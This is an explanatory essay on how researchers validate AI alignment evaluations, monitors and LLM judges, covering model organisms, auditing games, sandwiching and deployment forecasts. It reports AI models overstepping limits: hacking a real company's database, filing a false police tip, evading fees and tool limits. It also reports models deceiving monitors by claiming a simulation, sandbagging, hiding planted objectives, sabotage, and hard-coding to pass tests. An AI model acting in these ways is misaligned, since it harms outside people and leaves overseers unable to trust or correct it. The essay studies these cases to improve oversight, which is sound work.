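Researchers may only want to know which model misbehaves most. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) use geometry to work out when a judge can rank models correctly without any correct labels. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge must have the same error rates for every model, which they call constancy, and must flag real cases more often than clean ones. The flagged rate then always rises with the true rate, so the ranking is correct even though the true rates remain unknown.

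A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% would flag 10.5% of transcripts from a model that misbehaves in 10% of them, and 16% from a model that misbehaves in 20%. This ranks the two models correctly, because the judge misses the same share of misbehaviour in both. But if the second model conceals its misbehaviour better and the judge catches only 30% of it, its flagged rate drops to 10%, and it appears to misbehave slightly less than the first.

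With three or more levels, even constant error rates aren't enough to guarantee that models are ranked correctly. Suppose a judge scores behaviour as 0 for acceptable, 1 for mildly sycophantic or 2 for severely sycophantic, and its only error is to mistake half of the mild cases for severe ones. Model X is mildly sycophantic in 36% of transcripts, model Y is severely sycophantic in 20%, and the rest are acceptable. Their true average scores are 0.36 and 0.40, so Y is worse. But the judge gives X an average of 0.54 and Y 0.40, which makes X look worse. More transcripts would not correct the order, because the scores alone don't show how the judge confuses the levels.

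Vossler and colleagues therefore use Bayesian statistics. Researchers state what they believe about the judge's errors and can then vary those beliefs to see whether the ranking changes.

#### Modelling the shared bias

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, include shared bias in the model itself. Their system, also called JABER, decides whether to accept a label from a person or an AI model. It tracks the probabilities of four situations, in which the label is right or wrong and a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is active or inactive. After each new judgment, it updates these probabilities and then accepts the label, has another judge inspect it, gets a fresh label, sends the case to an arbiter or leaves it unresolved.

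Yang and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence can become almost certain that a wrong label is right. This happens when the bias pushes judges towards approval more strongly than the evidence pushes them away. Most inspections then end in approval, and the method counts each approval as independent evidence.

Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty but doesn't always show whether the label is right. A wrong label may be approved as often when the bias is active as a right label is when the bias is inactive, and more inspections then can't distinguish the two cases. In that case, if the label starts with a 70% chance of being right and the bias has a 30% chance of being active, the probability JABER assigns to a wrong label being right settles at about 84%, however many judges inspect it. A fresh label can help only if the bias affects it differently.

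In one simulation with high penalties for mistakes, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a version that assumed independence. These simulations favoured JABER, because they generated the judgments from its own model and gave it the strength of each bias. In practice, researchers have to list the possible biases and estimate their strength, which they can't do for a bias that nobody suspects.

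### Making judges agree more

Disagreement among judges is easy to measure without correct labels, so researchers can revise a rubric until the judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment*, the rubric experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether this improves accuracy. Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim split each rubric into separate clauses and had five judges from three companies apply them. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

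On SummEval's machine-written summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting random clauses barely changed it. Rewriting the contested clauses changed the judges' rank correlation with the expert ratings by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), which shows no sign of a gain but doesn't rule out a small one. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

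On all three datasets, the judges were slightly closer to the human ratings after the random edits than after the targeted edits, though each difference could have been chance. Han and Kim suggest that when the editing model resolves an ambiguous clause, it may choose a consistent reading that the annotators didn't have in mind. Opus 5.5 was itself one of the five judges, and two others were Claude models, so the edits may have suited how Claude models interpret text.

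Judges can agree on a wrong verdict, as two judges from different companies did in a preliminary check on one HealthBench criterion. A response meets this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Both judges passed a response that consisted entirely of questions asking for more information. One judge's explanation correctly concluded that the response should fail, but its verdict was a pass. The other judge gave a score without an explanation.

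Han and Kim conclude that disagreement among judges can show which clauses are ambiguous, but not what they should mean. To settle the meaning, they recommend returning to the instructions the annotators received or collecting a few human labels.

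## Validating against outcomes that arrive late or never

Experts and LLM judges usually rate the same test transcripts, so their agreement can't show whether an evaluation predicts what a model does after release. The most direct check is to score a model now and compare the score with the model's later behaviour, which psychologists call predictive validation. Concurrent validation compares the score with a criterion that is already available. For example, an employer can compare applicants' test scores with ratings of their work a year later (predictive), or compare current employees' test scores with their current ratings (concurrent). Checking an LLM judge against expert labels is concurrent validation.

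### Whether waiting makes a difference

Psychologists used to distrust concurrent studies because current employees have more experience than applicants and less reason to try hard on a test. *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984) averaged 366 validity coefficients from 99 articles and found little sign of the problem.

| Design | Coefficients | Average validity |
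|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 153 | 0.34 |
| Predictive, scores not used in hiring | 99 | 0.30 |
| Predictive, scores also used in hiring | 114 | 0.26 |

The comparison is rough because the three groups of studies covered different tests, jobs and criteria. The averages also give more weight to large samples, and one sample supplied about three-quarters of the people in the second row. But Schmitt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the two designs gave almost identical results for a single set of aptitude tests.

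Waiting should matter even less for AI in one respect, because a released model usually stays the same until its developer updates it, whereas workers learn and lose interest. But most of the criteria in the hiring studies, such as supervisors' ratings, wages and staff turnover, came from real jobs in both designs. The concurrent criterion for an alignment evaluation is usually an expert's opinion of a simulated conversation. The hiring result suggests that it matters little when researchers observe real work, not that they can skip observing it. A closer equivalent of a concurrent hiring study would be to run the evaluation on models that people already use and compare the scores with how those models are behaving.

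Later outcomes can also be contaminated. In the data from Schmitt and colleagues, evaluations by supervisors and peers correlated at 0.51 with later changes in status, such as promotions, compared with 0.28 for tests of general mental ability. The evaluators may have been perceptive, or they may have had a say in who was promoted. With AI, contamination can instead make an evaluation look less accurate than it is. If a company puts extra safeguards on a model because it scored badly, the model may cause fewer incidents than its score predicted.

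### Only released models have outcomes

The validity was lowest when employers had used the scores to choose whom to hire. Low scorers never started work, so the studies compared only people with fairly similar scores. This is range restriction. If a test correlates with the outcome at R among all candidates, and selection shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation among those selected is

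r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

When a company releases only the models that score well on an alignment evaluation, the correlation between scores and behaviour in use drops, even though the evaluation is just as good. Suppose the correlation would be 0.60 if the company released every model it trained. If it releases only the better-scoring half, the standard deviation of scores is about 0.60 times that of all the models, and the correlation drops to 0.41. If it releases only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation is 0.29.

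Claude Mythos 5 shows what the missing data might have contained. Anthropic trained one version with tasks designed to teach a model to stop at legitimate obstacles, and another without them. The version without the tasks scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. It later broke into a real company's database during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic concluded that leaving out the tasks had been a mistake. The small difference in scores may have been a real warning, but there is no record of the other version in use to compare.

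Researchers can run the formula in reverse to estimate R, since a company has scores for the models it holds back. The estimate assumes that scores and behaviour are related in the same way among unreleased models as among released ones. The wartime air force could check this kind of assumption by admitting pilots regardless of their scores, but a company could hardly justify releasing a model that had failed its safety tests just to check it.

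### Only flagged cases are investigated

Once a model is in use, nobody can read everything it does. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts and investigators confirm misbehaviour in 40 of the 50. If nobody checks the other 950, the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100%, because the only known cases are ones it flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because whether a case gets checked depends on the result of the test under study.

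A random check of the unflagged transcripts can correct the bias. If investigators read 95 of the 950 and find two more cases, the same rate across all 950 implies about 20 missed cases. The monitor would then have caught 40 of about 60 cases, so its sensitivity would be about 67%, and the rate of misbehaviour would be about 6%, not 4%. Because this estimate depends on only two cases, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 70, which would put the sensitivity between 36% and 95%. The correction also works only if the investigators recognise misbehaviour in the transcripts they read.

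Anthropic's search for incidents like the one with Mythos 5 missed a case for a related reason. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in July 2026. An AI agent that helped assemble the transcripts had overlooked some. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

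It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it provides much less evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no signs of internet access or that Claude fails to recognise.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. One of them, an LLM that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor had treated this claim as true.

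Like the monitor, people at first accepted the models' account. Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures and relied on the models' own statements that their targets were simulated. In September, after more analysis, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. If it had used its July interpretation to validate the monitor's view of Mythos 5's intentions, the two would have agreed. This is only one case, but it documents people and an LLM judge making the same mistake because they read the same text, which the studies of correlated errors could not do.

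### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The most serious outcomes may be too rare to count. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean transcripts are therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 cases a day at 10 million conversations a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean transcripts.

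The rule assumes that the researchers would have noticed any misbehaviour. If they rely on a monitor with a sensitivity of 67%, the limit rises to about 4.5/n. The rule also shows why a random check that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. If the investigators had found no misbehaviour in the 95 unflagged transcripts they checked, it could still have been present in 3.2% of all unflagged transcripts, or about 30 cases, and the monitor's sensitivity could have been as low as 57%.

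The trials must also resemble the situations that matter. Anthropic's four incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. Even many runs without incident on a properly isolated network would have revealed little about what the models would do with a real connection. Running one scenario 1,000 times also reveals far less than running 1,000 different ones, because whatever makes the model behave well in the first run probably does so in the rest.

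### Medicine's substitutes for the outcome

Doctors often have to judge a test before they can know the full outcome, and one substitute is clinical follow-up. If a scan finds no tumour and the patient is well a year later, researchers count the scan as correct. This works for diseases that reliably get worse, but less well for those that clear up without treatment or could have started after the scan. Engineers could follow a coding agent's changes for months to see which ones cause failures. But a planted bug that nothing triggers would stay hidden, and a failure alone wouldn't show whether the bug was deliberate.

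A second substitute is response to treatment. A doctor who suspects asthma may prescribe an inhaler and take an improvement as support for the diagnosis. This support is weak because the patient might have recovered anyway, but it can help distinguish between two explanations that look the same.

Anthropic's researchers did something similar by restarting models from points within the incident transcripts and changing the evidence the models saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed its targets were simulated, signs that they were real should have stopped it. Clearer signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often once researchers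 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These results are better evidence of the models' motives than the models' own explanations, although the researchers had to choose which clues to add.

#### A surrogate that misled

A third substitute is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome, as blood pressure does for strokes. A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. It compared drug and placebo only in patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so by the surrogate measure the treatment was working. Results published in 1991 covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Within about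 ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs affected the heart in other ways too, so suppressing the beats did not reduce the risk. Similarly, an alignment score might predict harm among models that nobody has trained to lower it, but stop predicting harm once developers train models to lower it.

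Anthropic's figures include a possible surrogate that would have ranked its models incorrectly. The company measured biased reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion, both during training and in separate simulated tests.

| Model | Training episodes flagged, late in training | Average score in simulated tests (1 is best, 10 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | about 4 |
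| Opus 5 | 2.7% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5 looked best in training and worst in the simulated tests. The training rates are hard to compare because the tasks differed between models, and the tasks mostly involved mild cases. Companies might still be tempted to use those rates as a surrogate because they already have the transcripts. The simulated tests are also only a surrogate for behaviour in use.

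### Do alignment scores predict behaviour in use?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) provides some direct evidence on OpenAI's models. It compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates later observed in use. The researchers predict these rates by having a new model continue the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, then counting the misbehaviour. They did this retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome, which makes that part a proper predictive study. The comparison covers 60 combinations of behaviour and release.

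The researchers also compared the simulation with the simple alternative of assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

| Change in the real rate | Behaviours | Simulation was closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 9 | 3 |
| 1.5-fold or more | 11 | 8 |

The simulation therefore helped most when behaviour was about to change, which is when a forecast is most useful. But nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change, and across all 20 behaviours its forecast was closer for only 11. It did better than forecasts from prompts chosen for their difficulty on six of nine behaviours. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted.

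A good match between the predicted and observed rates would show that the simulated conversations resemble real ones, but not that either rate is correct. If the same automated grader counts cases before and after release, both rates will omit any behaviour it can't detect.

The evidence on Anthropic's models is less encouraging. Its pre-release audits found no misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents, and the company says that building alignment evaluations representative of deployment is an open research problem. It has since built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs of a hacking exercise, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

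Mythos 5 looks unusually reckless in both these tests and the incidents, but Anthropic designed the tests with the incidents in mind, so they explain known behaviour and haven't yet predicted new behaviour. The models' ranking also depends on the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 27% of the hacking runs, well below Mythos 5's rate, but in another scenario it tried to break out of its restricted environment more often than Mythos 5 did (70% against 59%).

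The absolute rates are even harder to apply to real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Neither this rate nor the one from Anthropic's automated tester estimates how often the model misbehaves for customers. The automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and both tests ask the model to hack something and omit safeguards found in Anthropic's ordinary products.

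Simulated users are another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that tested customer-service agents with both simulated users and real users from four countries. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Compared with real users, simulated users made hard tasks look harder and moderately difficult ones look easier. They were also more polite and asked more questions. The study measured task completion rather than proper behavior, but sycophancy tests depend at least as much on the simulated user's manner.

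### When a model recognises a test

An unusually polite user may also lead a model to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make the model behave differently in the test than in use. The usual fear is that it will behave better, but it can also behave worse if it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test. The table gives two invented cases.

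| Misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test | Misbehaviour when it believes the situation is real | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 8.2% | 1.5% |

The evaluation understates the problem by more than half in the first case and overstates it more than fivefold in the second. Comparisons between models also become less reliable. If the next model differs from the first only in recognising 95% of tests, its test rate falls from 1.8% to 1.2%, so it looks a third safer even though it behaves the same in use.

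Anthropic's hacking exercise resembles the second case. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated either the whole environment (76% of those runs) or the people and companies in it (24%) as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they believed the harm was real.

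This does not make the results harmless. Models train largely in simulations and may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. A model's stated beliefs are also unreliable evidence of its awareness. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm from its actions more readily when researchers had told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

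Real conversations, like those in the OpenAI study, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They are harder to use for agents that act on websites or servers, because researchers would have to let the model act on the real systems or build convincing copies.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives examples of outcome data from models acting on real systems. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around fees or access tokens, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

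In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to say that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

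Anyone who compared Haiku 4.5's test scores with its known incidents in early September would have counted this run as clean. The people on the receiving end could not have reported the problem, because they never saw the message and it had no name on it. The developer found the problem only because it had a record of the run and eventually examined it. Calculating a rate from a list of such cases also requires knowing how many similar runs were checked and how many of those gave the model a chance to do harm.

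Even after a late outcome arrives, someone has to rate it, and in this case the first ratings came from Anthropic, the company that made the model. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic concluded that Claude was probably just producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone, and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from a witness. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether to label the run as deception or as the result of careless instructions.

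Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms its monitoring can catch such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use and stops them from producing this kind of evidence.

### Models that don't last long enough

By the time outcomes accumulate, the model that caused them is often out of date. The incident Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6 from January, and by September the company was already testing Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Outcomes from old models can still help validate an evaluation, as long as the evaluation measures the same thing in the new ones.

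Testing whether an evaluation predicts later behaviour takes many models. If its scores correlated at 0.50 with later behaviour across 16 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.80. A company that released a model every two months would need more than two and a half years to collect that many. During that time it would probably change the evaluation, as Anthropic did when it added tests based on the incidents. Keeping some tests unchanged would make the scores comparable over time, but developers might train for those tests, and later models might recognise them.

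The OpenAI study gathers evidence faster by forecasting the rates of many behaviours at each release, which yields 60 comparisons from three models. But the comparisons are not independent, since one unusual change in training or one faulty grader could affect dozens of them. They also cover only behaviours that someone thought to track. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it had no forecast for what Mythos 5 did in one.

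## Testing evaluations on models with known faults

Researchers can plant a fault in a model instead of waiting for one to appear in use. They train or instruct the model to misbehave in a particular way, hide this from the evaluators, and check whether the evaluation detects it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

This method gives researchers the answer key they otherwise lack, because they know about the fault without asking anyone to rate a transcript. If an expert and an LLM judge both overlook a planted bug, researchers can tell that both are wrong even though they agree.

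### Bloom's ten quirks

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom this way as well as against their hand labels. They wrote instructions that gave a Claude model one of ten quirks, such as becoming peppier during a conversation. For each quirk, they compared 50 conversations with the instructed model to 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. They hid the instructions from the agent that ran the conversations and from the judge. The instructed model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks.

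This test covers Bloom's scenarios and conversations as well as its judge, while the hand labels cover only the judge. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the peppy model scored only about 1 point above the baseline on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. Even a perfect judge would have missed most of the difference, because GPT-5 rarely brought out the behaviour.

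The tenth quirk was self-promotion, and Bloom gave both models similar scores. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. Bloom's scores were right, and the assumption that the ordinary model didn't have the fault was wrong. Researchers know which faults they have added to a model, but not which ones it already had. Here they had to read the transcripts to find out, and that method has the weaknesses of human ratings.

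Like self-promotion, hard-coding was already present in a baseline model. Hard-coding means writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, and Bloom's summary for that model reported a 42% rate of high susceptibility to it. The quirk test therefore shows that Bloom can distinguish models that show more of a behaviour from those that show less, but not that its elicitation rates are correct.

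The test also made Bloom's task easier because the instructions for each model organism reused the exact description of the behaviour that Bloom received. If the description left out part of the behaviour, the model organism and Bloom would both leave it out, so the test could not reveal the omission.

### Auditing games

Bloom tests for a behaviour specified in advance, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know which behaviour to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed testing such open-ended investigations with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault and others try to discover it. In their game, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting whatever its reward models rated highly, and it had been trained to keep this secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. In another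 game, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. A successful audit therefore validates the method only for auditors with similar access.

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game many times. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it could do worse on an unfamiliar one.

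In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. One of the researchers, who didn't know which models were which, had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly.

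Petri's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the system combined thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

Three saboteurs are too few to show how sensitive the audit is. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, clearing two benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

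### What a detection rate measures

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as having it. They then used two kinds of further training to teach the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

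With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With summaries of Petri transcripts as well, it found 30.9%. The averages conceal large differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Found by conversation alone (of 64 runs) | Found with Petri summaries (of 64 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 | 37 |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 | 41 |

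These results don't show the best Petri can do, because it used default scenarios that mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. But they show that a detection rate for one fault doesn't validate an evaluation of another.

The rates also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. A detection rate therefore reflects both the evaluation and the particular model organisms used to test it.

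It also describes only sensitivity. The investigator made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right. Someone who picked ten at random from the list of 14 behaviours would succeed 71% of the time without examining the model, compared with 58% for the best tool. Haiku 4.5 had no such list, but the example shows why a validation study must also count false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues saw some when they altered models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

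Bloom's problem with self-promotion can occur here too. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had, so an investigator could find a real fault and still be scored as having failed.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests human supervisors rather than whether an evaluation can find a planted fault. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 study led by Samuel Bowman. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts' answers later show how well the supervision worked. For instance, non-experts might judge a model's answers about a research paper after reading only the abstract, while the experts have read the whole paper.

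The method can reveal errors that would go unnoticed if non-experts' ratings were the criterion. It can also show whether a form of assistance helps non-experts. In the 2022 study, people who consulted a model answered questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried to improve on this with other simple forms of assistance, but found no overall gain in accuracy in either of its two studies.

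Recent results are more encouraging for debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) started about half of its judges with a correct belief and the other half with a wrong one, to separate judges who correct a mistake from those who are talked out of a correct answer. Human judges corrected their judgments, but weaker AI judges did not. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people saw only one side's argument and accepted more errors as it became more convincing. An opponent who points out the errors may help people, but a team can't assume that it will also help a cheap LLM judge.

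Debate may still help weaker AI judges in other uses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate improves the training labels these judges provide. It also cites earlier work in which oversight became less successful as the gap between the overseer and the model grew.

Sandwiching depends on experts who know the answer. If the experts and the model share a misconception, non-experts who accept it will appear to supervise well. Where no expert knows the answer, researchers have to extrapolate from easier questions.

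### The sickest patients and the healthiest controls

Doctors have long seen tests perform well on known cases and worse in ordinary use. Researchers often evaluate a test by comparing patients who have an established diagnosis with healthy volunteers. The patients tend to be what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the volunteers are unusually healthy, which inflates specificity. Together, these effects are called spectrum bias.

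In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues estimated from 184 studies of diagnostic tests that studies with separate groups of patients and controls overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) compared with studies of ordinary clinical populations. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a ratio of 4 × 9, or 36. Tripling it gives 108, the ratio for a test with, for example, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of about 92%.

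The size of the bias varies. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test and found similar accuracy after excluding the four with obvious control groups. Sensitivity across the remaining five was 0.80, but the confidence interval (0.59 to 0.92) was too wide to rule out a moderate bias.

Planted faults can produce the same bias. Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of blatant faults and 30% of subtle ones. It will catch 84% of the planted faults if 90% of them are blatant, but only 42% of the faults that arise in training if 20% of them are blatant.

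The audit by Treutlein and colleagues shows that saboteurs are easier to detect when the controls are unusually well-behaved. Its benign models misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the audit had used the released version for comparison, Petri's average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs without a human reader.

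Planted faults may also differ in kind from natural ones. Researchers usually install them with a short burst of training on one topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms for traces of this training. The difference between a model's internal activity before and after the training can reveal the topic, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A fault that developed gradually, while the model was learning thousands of other things, might leave no such trace. An evaluation that depends on the trace could then find every planted fault and miss the natural ones.

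### Making planted faults more realistic

Researchers can respond to spectrum bias by varying the difficulty. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study in which examiners tried to recognise who had taken a drug. For every drug tested at more than one dose, they did worse at the lower dose. Alignment researchers can similarly plant sabotage at several levels of subtlety and report a detection rate for each rather than one average. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs are a small example. Petri's overall report identified the one that had learned from examples of egregious sabotage, but not the two that had learned from mostly subtle ones.

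Planting the same fault with several methods shows whether a result depends on the method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with several interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model that describes another model's internal activity.

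The results differed greatly between planting methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. The activation oracle identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 16% of the time when a different model learned the quirk from the first model's outputs. The rate was about 11% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's normal training, which is the closest of their methods to how a fault might really arise. This supports the suspicion that the usual methods make faults too easy to find, at least for tools that look inside a model.

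Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined organisms that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their original training had taught them to answer only yes or no, and one gave no explanation even when asked. An auditor would have learned more from a model that could still talk normally. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that an organism keeps the general abilities of the model it came from and still reasons like that model.

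These checks don't yield a simple correction. In one set of models with planted medical biases, an interpretability tool revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage from planting a bias can raise or lower the detection rate.

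A more natural approach is to let the fault emerge, though the more naturally a fault arises, the harder it usually is to confirm. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training models only on conversations in which the user is right and the model agrees. Some models then also agree with users who are wrong, although no example taught them to. Researchers can verify this fault because the questions have known answers. They are less certain about emergent faults that they can't check this way, such as Claude Mythos 5's recklessness, which Anthropic at first underestimated.

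### Why a miss can be more informative

If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, an evaluation that finds them provides only weak evidence that it works, while one that misses a planted fault provides strong evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a researcher thinks an evaluation is equally likely to be good or poor. The table uses invented detection rates to show how the result of one test should change that estimate.

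| Planted fault | Good evaluation finds it | Poor evaluation finds it | Probability it is good after a find | Probability it is good after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

If a fault is easy to detect, finding it barely changes the estimate of how well an evaluation works, but missing it lowers that estimate sharply. Finding a hard fault is more informative than missing one. The faults in most model organisms so far are probably closer to the easy kind. For instance, before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, an auditor could often discover the behaviour just by asking.

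When an evaluation misses a planted fault, researchers can also trace where the evidence got lost, which helps them repair the evaluation. The weak result with GPT-5 pointed to a problem in Bloom's conversations, and Petri's failure to detect two saboteurs pointed to a problem in the step that combines transcripts. Detecting a planted fault doesn't show researchers what to repair, and the evaluation may have picked up a side effect of the planting that real faults would lack.

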